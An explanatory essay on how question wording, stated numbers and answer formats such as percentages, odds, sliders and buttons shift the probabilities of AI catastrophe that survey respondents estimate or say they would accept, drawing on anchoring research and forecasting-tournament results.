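# How stated probabilities and question framing change the catastrophic AI risk people say they would accept

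## What it means to ask people how much catastrophic risk they accept

In surveys of acceptable AI risk, members of the public or experts say how high a probability of an AI-caused catastrophe they would accept. Interest in the answers comes mainly from risk management. Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits on risk, and some researchers want public input to shape similar criteria for AI, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. A number used as a limit should not change much with how the question is asked.

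In SARA 2025, an Australian survey of 933 people, 94% of respondents expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, while the other half accepted that risk or did not rule it out. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample expected AI to be as safe as commercial aviation but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe.

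The two standards are hard to compare until they have the same form. Dividing 100 by a percentage gives the N in "1 in N", so 2% is 1 in 50. Dividing 100 by N gives the percentage, so 1 in 30 million, the risk of dying on one flight, is about 0.0000033%. A 1% risk is therefore 300,000 times as large. This comparison is rough because it sets one traveller's risk on one trip against a single chance of disaster for everybody. Survey researchers often call the "1 in N" form "odds". Strictly, odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 2% is odds of 1 to 49, but the difference hardly matters for small risks.

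The table below compares some risks in both forms. The nuclear limits and the limit per flight-hour come from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and the other figures come from Noetel.

| Percentage | Odds | Where the number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 50 | Low end of expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | Risk in the Australian question about climate and lifespan |
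| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | UK nuclear industry: risk of death "unacceptable" above this, per plant-year |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | UK nuclear industry: "broadly acceptable" below this, per plant-year |
| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | Death on a commercial flight, per flight |
| 0.0000001% | 1 in 1 billion | Aviation limit for failures that prevent safe flight and landing, per flight-hour |

### Concern, likelihood estimate and tolerance

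Polls about AI catastrophe measure at least three different things, and news reports tend to run them together.

Concern is how much a prospect worries someone. A typical question would be "How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction?" In April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 American adults a similar question about nine possible extinction threats. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) gives the shares who were "concerned" or "very concerned" about each. People may worry about an event because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

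A likelihood estimate is how probable a person thinks a catastrophe is. For example, a survey might ask, "What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" The answer is a belief about the world, and events can prove it badly wrong. Tolerance is the highest probability the person would accept, which a survey could measure by asking, "What is the highest chance of that outcome you would accept?" This answer is a value judgement, so a forecast can't refute it.

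The chance of catastrophe a person expects does not determine the chance they would accept. Someone may put the chance at 10% and be willing to accept 1%, while a neighbour puts it at 0.1% and would accept nothing above zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the size of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, as a matter of estimation. It cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. It treats the highest p(doom) a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth as a separate question about values.

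Some poll wordings fall between the categories. In October 2025, 25% of Australians agreed that AI "presents a risk of human extinction" within twenty years, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). A respondent who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably agree, since 1% is a risk, or disagree, since extinction probably won't happen. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but respondents may have different probabilities in mind for "moderate". Neither poll measured how much risk people would accept. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, found that lay people can estimate the yearly deaths from a hazard about as technical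 experts do, but that when they judge its "risk" they also weigh factors such as its potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. A poll about "risk" may therefore pick up dread as well as probability.

Few surveys ask the same people both how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* did, surveying 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026. In that survey, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, and 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. The 61% figure doesn't show what that level was, since it would include someone who estimates a 1% risk and would accept 0.5% as well as someone who estimates 30% and would accept 20%. According to the institute's press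 release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the acceptable level was the threshold respondents would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They might have named a different level for AI that brought no such advantage, and another for AI that cured cancer.

### Four ways to ask for a tolerance

The most direct method is to ask "What is the highest probability of an AI catastrophe you would accept?" and have respondents write down a number. This gives the researcher a full range of answers, from which to take a median, and avoids suggesting a figure to respondents. But few people have practice in choosing between one in ten thousand and one in ten million, and the format of the answer box may influence the number they give.

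Answering yes or no to a stated number, as in "Would you accept a 1% chance?", is easier than naming a number oneself, but it gives the researcher less information. A "no" shows only that the person's tolerance is below 1%, which could mean 0.9%, one in a billion or zero. A "yes" shows only that it is 1% or more. To trace how tolerance varies across a population, researchers have to ask different groups about different numbers and plot the share who accept each one. The stated number may also act as an anchor, pulling answers towards itself.

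Trade-off questions ask people to weigh risk against something else. Some offer a benefit in exchange for accepting a risk, as the Australian question about climate and lifespan did. Others offer a lower risk in exchange for a delay, such as waiting ten more years to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 1%. A person who chooses the delay considers a three-percentage-point reduction in risk worth a ten-year wait. But we still don't know whether they would accept the remaining 1%, because both options carried some risk and they couldn't reject both.

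The benchmark question, finally, states no probability: "Should AI be as safe as commercial aviation?" Most people can answer it, since they have a feeling for how safe flying is. The analyst then turns the answer into a number, which depends heavily on the unit. Noetel's figure is 1 in 30 million per flight, while the regulatory limit for the most serious failures is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If an AI system is treated as an aircraft that never lands, that hourly limit adds up to about 1 in 114,000 over the 8,760 hours of a year. Respondents who agree to the benchmark have not chosen among these figures, all of which are "as safe as flying" in some sense, although the largest is nearly 9,000 times the smallest.

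### From accident statistics to questionnaires

Before researchers asked people what risks they accept, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried in 1969 to infer this from the risks society already takes, a method known as revealed preference. As Slovic and colleagues describe it, the method assumed that society has arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit for each activity, so researchers can infer what people find acceptable from accident records and economic data. Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes a risk about eight times as high acceptable. He also concluded that the public accepts risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as high as those it accepts from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

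Starr's cube law did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. Part of his case rested on miners, whose accident rates climbed steeply with their wages. But miners also earn something for the work itself, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for that, the remaining "risk pay" rose almost linearly with the danger. For voluntary activities in general, they found that an exponent of 1.8 fit the data best. The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, didn't belong on the graph because it had no measured benefit. Without it, the exponent jumped to about six. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify 2, 3.5 or 64 times the risk, depending on the data used. Otway and Cohen did not regard their own curves as correct either. They wrote that with so few points, moving one could change the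 result, and concluded that a simple mathematical law of this kind probably does not exist.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues instead asked people directly what risks they would accept. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how risky and how beneficial 30 activities and technologies were, and what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They generally found present risks too high, which is a problem for Starr's method because it takes present risks as a record of what people accept. The present risks they judged also bore little systematic relation to benefit. But the levels of risk they called acceptable rose with benefit, which is consistent with Starr's findings.

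Seventy-six members of one organisation do not represent a country, but many similar studies followed. Slovic and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that voluntariness is only one of several qualities that affect how much risk people accept, along with familiarity, control, fairness, how well people understand the hazard and how catastrophic it could be. An AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar and, for nearly everyone, involuntary, so the risk people tolerate from cars or X-rays is a doubtful guide to what they would tolerate from AI.

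People who are asked how much risk they accept may never have considered the matter, and may make up a preference on the spot from whatever the question supplies. Accident statistics avoid this problem because they reflect choices, such as a miner's decision to take a dangerous job, that people make whether or not a researcher is watching. The psychologists who had championed questionnaires soon recognized the problem. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned that people may lack well-formed preferences on complex and novel issues, and that the values they express may then depend on "subtle aspects of how the question is posed". The report also argued that there is "no single all-purpose number" for a society's acceptable risk, because people accept or reject options, each with its own benefits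 and alternatives, and risk is only one part of an option. This second objection would hold even if wording had no effect.

### Where a catastrophe begins

Extinction means that no human beings survive, while survey designers decide what counts as a "catastrophe". The Institute for Security and Technology set the threshold at 10 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 272 experts, set it much lower. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an event could qualify with more than 1 million deaths or with more than $100 billion in financial losses, an amount that a single severe hurricane can cause. Using that definition, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These figures estimate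 how likely catastrophes are, so it would be a mistake to compare them with the risk of human extinction that someone would accept.

People's estimates of risk depend on whether they are asked about catastrophe or extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 6% chance of extinction. For "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%. The estimate for catastrophe was therefore about three times the estimate for extinction among experts, and nine times among superforecasters. These figures measure only how likely people thought each outcome was. The risk people would accept probably also depends on severity, since a person might accept some chance of a catastrophe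 but none of extinction.

### Testing whether wording matters

Researchers use split-sample experiments to test whether a question's wording changes people's answers. They write two versions of the question and randomly assign each respondent to see one. The groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the wording. Showing both versions to the same person works less well because people notice the repetition and make their answers consistent.

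*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems might come to have experiences of their own, has two versions of a forecasting question. The first asks for the probability by a given date, and the second asks for the year in which a given probability is reached. Among AI researchers, about 270 people answered the first version and about 250 the second. Groups of this size reveal only fairly large effects, since with 250 people in each and answers near 50%, two shares have to differ by about 9 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

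When people accept more risk under one version of a question than another, the meaning of the gap depends on how the versions differ. In equivalence framing, the versions are logically equivalent, such as "a 2% chance of catastrophe" and "a 98% chance that no catastrophe happens". Someone with a settled tolerance of 1% should reject both. If many more people accept the 98% version, at least some of the answers do not express a settled tolerance. In emphasis framing, the versions stress different true considerations. One group might read about new medicines from AI and the other about AI-designed pathogens. If the first group accepts more risk, its members need not have made a mistake, because the two groups read different information.

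The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of how likely Americans think extinction is, was designed to compare "go extinct" with "be wiped out". Both phrases mean that nobody is left alive, but "wiped out" suggests that someone or something caused it.

Adding a benefit to a question is a bigger change than either kind of framing, because it changes what people are being offered. The Australians who wanted airline-grade safety but did not refuse a 1% risk may therefore have been consistent, since the 1% risk came with a solution to climate change and twenty more years of life, while the aviation benchmark came with no benefit. To measure how much of such a gap comes from wording, a researcher has to keep the offer the same and change only the words, the numbers or the form of the answer.

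## Experiments on answer formats: percentages, odds, sliders and words

So far, experiments on answer formats for questions about AI catastrophe seem to have measured only how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. The results still matter for questions about acceptable risk, because people have to answer those using the same percentage boxes, sliders or buttons.

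The biggest effect came from a side project of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. While experts and superforecasters debated the risk of extinction, the institute asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions and had them answer in percentages. The graduates were largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates' medians fell so neatly between those of the experts and the superforecasters that Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists.

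The institute then went back to the same people, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of each outcome.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters, percentage | Experts, percentage | Public, percentage | Public, "1 in X" after examples |
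|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's first estimate for AI, given as a percentage, is 600,000 times as large as its second, given as odds. For extinction from any cause, the factor is 750,000. Multiplying the AI figures by a world population of 8 billion gives 160 million expected deaths from the percentage and about 270 from the odds.

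The ratio between the two risks barely changed with the answer format. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI when respondents wrote percentages, and twice as high when they wrote odds. This is limited evidence, but respondents may have had a fairly steady sense of how the risks compare and almost no sense of how large either one is.

### Which change did the work

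The follow-up changed several things at once. Respondents wrote odds instead of percentages, and they had just read examples that included some extremely rare events. The odds format also made very small risks easier to enter. Whole numbers from 1 to 99 come naturally in a percentage box, where 1 in 30 million has to be typed as 0.0000033, but after "1 in" a person can enter a smaller risk just by adding zeros. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and someone who had said 2% and then read about the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president may have concluded that the researchers found the first answer too high. The institute did not report a group that saw the examples but kept the percentage box, or one that wrote odds without seeing examples, so its figures cannot show which change mattered most.

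A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* sketched an experiment to separate the effect of the odds format from that of the rare events used as examples. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. A sharp drop in only the first group's estimates would point to the rare examples as the cause, while a drop in only the second group's would point to the odds format.

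The percentage box cannot be the whole explanation. When the same public gave percentages for AI-caused extinction by 2030, the median was 0.001%, so half of them answered that low or lower without seeing examples such as lightning. The institute later repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggested that these people may be badly calibrated, or that they may be using whatever number is lowest to say that they consider the risk very small.

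People can use percentages as adjectives in the same way. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI. The interviewer asked whether that meant she saw no chance of extinction, and Khan, in Karger's paraphrase, put it at perhaps 15%. That is near the bottom of a scale that runs to 100, but it is more than twice the 6% probability that the tournament experts gave for extinction from all causes.

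No one can check whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth, and a forecaster's record on other questions is not much help in deciding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that accuracy on such questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

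Karger therefore wants to test formats on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from bee and wasp stings. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying that way was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez began to reason that fatal stings were probably somewhat more common than that. So reference examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it. They also provide real information, so the fall in the public's estimates may not be due to anchoring alone.

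### Reading and writing "1 in N"

Percentages become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, suggest that frequencies such as "1 in 20 people" may work better there, but they also review evidence that people misjudge frequencies. Readers generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", and "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20", although all three are equal. Comparisons are harder still when the second number varies. Someone choosing between a 1 in 500 risk and a 1 in 700 risk may think the second is bigger because 700 is the bigger number, even though that risk is 29% smaller.

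This may be consistent with the institute's survey, in which estimates given as odds were much lower, because reading a risk is different from writing one down. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, a person who wants to convey "hardly any risk" has to go well past 1 in 1,000 before the number feels small enough. One of the institute's readers made a similar point, adding that people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lottery wins, and percentages for events like elections, where either side might win. Confusion could also have lowered the median, if some respondents who thought extinction fairly likely typed a large X to say so.

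Schneider and colleagues advise communicators to keep the denominator constant and to give the same risk in more than one form. With a constant denominator, the public's two medians for AI become 20 million in a billion and 33 in a billion, and a respondent would find it hard to mistake them for the same opinion.

### Whether specialists would move as far

If experts respond to answer formats as the public did, much of the size of the expert estimates cited in debates about AI risk comes from asking for them as percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, doubted that the effect would be as strong among experts, because most of them had already thought about these topics and the question would influence their answers less. The employee also expected superforecasters to be more comfortable with probabilities and odds than the public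 is.

The reader who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be weaker but was not reassured, because an effect of six orders of magnitude can shrink a lot and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, as the reader supposed, the median superforecaster's estimate would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the median expert's from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters, and the widest disagreement of the tournament would disappear.

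The superforecasters' answers give the employee some indirect support. Their highest percentage for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero, so at least one of them went down to 1 in 100 billion or less unprompted. Most of the AI experts stayed between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. These answers don't show whether the superforecasters would stick to such tiny numbers, which only a second question in the other format would test. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds version on either group, and no such test seems to have appeared since.

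Forecasters of every kind also struggle with very small probabilities. People usually treat them as zero but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it, as Morris explained in a 2023 post written with the institute. A survey question about extinction asks people to think about such an event. The post suggests asking for comparisons instead, such as whether the risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. By 2024 the institute was also running an experiment, led by researcher Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask about low-probability events. Karger said that some formats had produced more accurate forecasts, but that with only a few hundred participants so far, the finding might not hold up.

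### Boxes, sliders and buttons

Format also matters when everyone answers in percentages. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, read an argument for AI risk, and then estimated it again. They typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, but people who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suspects that the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers stand out and seem more respectable.

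There may be a duller cause too. Before anyone can average ranges, somebody has to turn them into numbers, and AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean when it calculated how far people moved. For the 5–25% button this gives 11%, where the midpoint would be 15%. A person who privately thought 20% would thus enter the data as 11% with buttons and as 20% with a text box, without having changed their mind. (The overall median was also 11%, perhaps by coincidence.)

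People who used the slider changed their answers more often after reading the argument, both upwards and downwards, which AI Impacts attributes to the difficulty of hitting the same spot twice. In the main round, 65% of all respondents repeated their first answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Some of the changes had little to do with the quality of the arguments. Respondents rated a decoy argument, which claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production, about as compelling as the real ones. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their answer from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking, so its finding about buttons justifies running a proper experiment but little else.

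If including a "<1%" button lowers people's answers, a list with few low options might raise them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used such a list at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Only one range lay below 5%, and four started at 40% or higher. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. In 2023, AI researchers who could enter any number gave a median of 5% in answer to nearly the same question.

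The ranges may explain some of that gap. The middle one was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which could attract people with no firm view, and before the talk only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their answers. But the two groups also differed in many other ways. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. Their question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. Kestin and Soares list all these differences, including the ranges. Their before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because the format stayed the same while the median rose to the 60–80% range.

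Ranges also hide differences between low probabilities. "Under 5%" includes both 4% and 1 in 30 million, and Kestin and Soares counted every such answer as 2.5% when they calculated averages. If the institute's survey had used the same ranges, most of the huge gap between its two public medians would not have shown up.

### Words against percentages

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults to say in words how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In June it asked another 2,407 for a percentage. The results seem irreconcilable, since 66% said "not at all likely" in April and the average estimate in June was 26%.

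Some of the conflict is only apparent. The 66% refers to the next ten years, whereas the June question ran until 2100. For the next fifty years, which is closer to the June period, 46% chose "not at all likely". The June poll was also mainly about a public statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and reading it may have raised some estimates. The mean is also less typical of the June answers than the median of 15% or the most common answer of about 1%, both reported by Rethink Priorities.

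Even so, the polls are consistent only if "not at all likely" means something quite different from zero. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 13% of American adults would answer exactly 0 to the June question, whereas 46% chose "not at all likely" in April. If that 46% corresponds to the lowest 46% of answers in June, ignoring the difference in dates, the phrase covers answers from zero to nearly 15%. This is a rough reconstruction from two separate samples, but the phrase would have to cover a wide range under any plausible matching.

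Different verbal scales can also produce different results. In a YouGov poll from the same spring, 44% called extinction from AI "somewhat" or "very" likely, twice the 22% who told Rethink Priorities that it was at least "moderately likely" within fifty years. YouGov set no time limit, so its respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. Official definitions also vary. "Unlikely" means 0–33% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Schneider and colleagues, but it meant 5–20% on the Harvard list.

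The mean of 26% is far above the most common answer of 1% because the answers are skewed. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 and 90%, their mean would be 26%, their median 15% and their most common answer 1%, much as in the June poll. If the last person said 60% instead of 90%, the mean would drop to 23% and the median would stay the same. If the three who said 1% said one in a million instead, their answers would be 10,000 times smaller, but the mean would fall by only 0.3 percentage points and the median would not change. The mean therefore mostly reflects the high answers and barely changes with differences among the very low ones. The institute's median of 1 in 30 million shows that at least half the respondents gave extremely low answers, but if one person in twenty had answered "1 in 2", the mean would still have been at least 2.5%.

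People favour round numbers like 1, 5, 10 and 50, so answers cluster on a few values. A reader of the tournament results noted that this can give the median a narrow margin of error even when respondents disagree widely, because many of those near the middle may have given the same number.

An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Researchers call the resulting bump in the data the fifty-fifty blip. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how 1,202 people interpreted probabilities given as words, numbers or both. Numbers, with or without words, brought people closer to the intended meaning, helped them tell low probabilities from high ones and weakened the blip. Interpreting somebody else's probability is easier than estimating one for an event that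 has never happened, but the result is still a reason not to rely on words alone. A separate "don't know" option in a survey could catch some of the people who would otherwise answer 50%.

### From likelihood estimates to tolerance

Some of these effects should carry over to questions about acceptable risk. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages can't state a tolerance between zero and 1%, the range that contains all the numerical limits aviation and nuclear regulators use. A "1 in X" blank allows answers in that range but can confuse respondents, because the highest risk they would accept corresponds to the smallest X. If odds also sound riskier than the equivalent percentage, people should accept less risk when they answer in odds. This effect would be in the same direction as the one in the institute's survey, though nothing suggests it would be the same size.

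Other effects may differ between likelihood estimates and tolerances. Few people give zero as a likelihood estimate, but it is a natural tolerance. Someone who finds any chance of human extinction unacceptable can say so with a slider, a button or a blank, so answers from a sample full of such people would look very stable across formats. The lightning figure only helps people grasp how small 1 in 300,000 is when they estimate a likelihood. When they are asked what risk they would accept, they could also take it as a hint about what is reasonable, because everyone already lives with that risk.

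The most serious mistake is to compare a likelihood estimate given in one format with a tolerance given in another. Suppose a survey finds a median likelihood of 2%, answered as a percentage, and a median tolerance of 1 in a million, answered as odds. The public would appear to think AI is 20,000 times riskier than it should be. But the change of format, together with a few examples, could produce that entire gap, since the institute's respondents gave two answers about a single event that differed by a factor of 600,000.

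Very small probabilities also make it hard to set a limit on risk. According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger and be much more cautious. One reader objected that the mistakes are mostly overestimates, because people hardly ever think about events as rare as 0.000001% and so say 0.001% for anything that seems as unlikely as possible. If so, the rule would add a margin of safety to estimates that are already too high.

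No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to state the highest AI risk they would accept as either a percentage or odds. Karger has wondered whether the format might affect people's views about what to do much less than it affects their probabilities. If so, asking people whether they accept a stated risk would be safer than asking them to fill in a blank, although the stated number could act as an anchor.

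## Experiments on numbers stated in the question

People asked "Would you accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe?" see a number before they give one of their own. Psychologists have studied how such numbers affect answers since the 1970s. Their experiments cover trivia, prices and the likelihood of nuclear war, but apparently not the AI risk people would accept, so they offer evidence about risk tolerance only by analogy.

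### How a stated number pulls an answer

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just been given, an effect Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

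They explained it as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too early. The anchor can even come from people's own first steps in a calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there. Both medians were far below the correct product, 40,320.

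A rival account is that the anchor affects which reasons come to mind. People deciding whether the share of African countries is above or below 65% consider whether it might be 65% and think of facts that fit, such as how many countries Africa has. They still have those facts in mind when they make their own estimate. A third account is that the anchor changes how big other numbers feel. After 65%, 45% seems modest, so someone with a vague impression of "a fair number of countries" picks a higher percentage to express it.

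These accounts have different implications for a survey about AI. A stated 1% might change people's opinion, at least for the moment, by making them think of reasons to take the risk, or it might only change how big other numbers feel, so that they report the same opinion differently. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, calls the mechanism a long-standing enigma. Scott Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a study in which George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees. Absurd anchors like this one worked as well as plausible ones. Selective recall can't easily explain that, because nobody can think of reasons why San Francisco would be that hot. Insufficient adjustment fits better, since people adjusting down from 558 could stop at the hottest temperature they find believable.

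A number in a survey question may also influence answers because respondents take it as a hint about what a sensible person would accept. Someone who reads "1%" may reasonably assume that the researchers chose it for a reason. This cannot explain the wheel result, because everyone could see that the wheel's number was random.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether people give the same odds when they choose a value themselves as when they judge one they are given. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a given side of each value. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds. If both procedures measured the same beliefs, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events it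 had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, and the second group was too cautious.

Trade-off questions about AI can be reversed in the same way. Researchers can state a benefit and ask what risk people would accept for it, or state a risk and ask what benefit would justify it. Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk for twenty extra years of life should also answer "twenty years" when asked how many extra years would justify a 1% risk. Given the results of the experiment with odds, most people probably would not answer this consistently.

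### Nuclear war at 1% and at 90%

Anchors might have less influence on subjects that people care about more than the membership of the United Nations, so Plous asked about the likelihood of nuclear war. More than 2,000 people received one of several versions of the survey between January 1985 and May 1987. Some respondents first judged whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%. Others were asked about 90%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their best estimate as a percentage, and a third group gave an estimate without seeing any number.

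In every version, people who had seen 1% gave lower estimates than those who had seen no number, and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Whether the question asked about a war occurring or not occurring made no significant difference. The effect of the stated number also didn't seem to depend on how much respondents knew about nuclear issues or how worried they were.

The nuclear war experiment is the closest anchoring experiment to a survey about AI catastrophe, because nuclear war is also frightening and has no track record from which to calculate a probability. But it measured how likely people thought the event was, not how much risk they would accept. The chapter gives only the direction of the shifts, without the average estimate in each group, so we can't tell whether an anchor of 1% lowers a typical estimate by a few points or by most of its value. The anchors were also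 at opposite ends of the percentage scale, whereas the stated risks that matter most for a safety limit are all at the bottom, where 0.01% and one in a million may both look like "almost nothing".

Anchoring is hard to remove. *What have I just done?*, a paper on how people judge their own recent behaviour, cites evidence that anchoring persists even when people are warned about it or rewarded for accuracy. People who deliberately try to resist an anchor usually still move their estimates towards it, according to *Anchoring effect*. Plous recommends thinking of a second anchor that is equally extreme in the opposite direction, but does not present this as a tested remedy. A survey could follow this advice by mentioning both 1% and one in a billion, though the choice of pair might still affect the answers.

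Expertise doesn't protect people much from the influence of a stated number. Plous describes an experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale in which estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, toured a house that had been appraised at $135,000. The agents received the same ten-page packet about the property, except that the listing price varied. Those who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Only about one in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. AI researchers who say how much catastrophic risk they would accept have much less information to base their answer on than these agents had.

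A number in one question can also affect the answer to a later one. In 1984, a national poll asked Americans whether they would support a missile defence able to shoot down 90% of Soviet missiles and bombers. Plous warns that the 90% figure could anchor people's later estimates of how well such a defence would work. Similarly, a survey that first asks whether people would accept a 1% risk from AI may pull their later likelihood estimates towards 1%. The gap between how much risk people expect and how much they would accept would then depend partly on the question order.

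### Saying yes or no to a price

Economists use a method called contingent valuation to estimate the value of things that aren't bought and sold, such as a clean coastline, by asking people what they would pay. The question can be open ("What is the most you would pay?") or a referendum, which asks each household whether it would vote for a project at a stated cost. Different households see different costs, and the share who say yes at each cost shows how willingness to pay varies across the population. Yes-or-no questions about acceptable risk have the same structure, with a probability in place of the cost.

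The referendum format had largely replaced the open one by the late 1990s, partly because its defenders believed it gave people a better incentive to answer truthfully. It also produced substantially higher values. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, concluded that anchoring, rather than incentives, was the likely cause.

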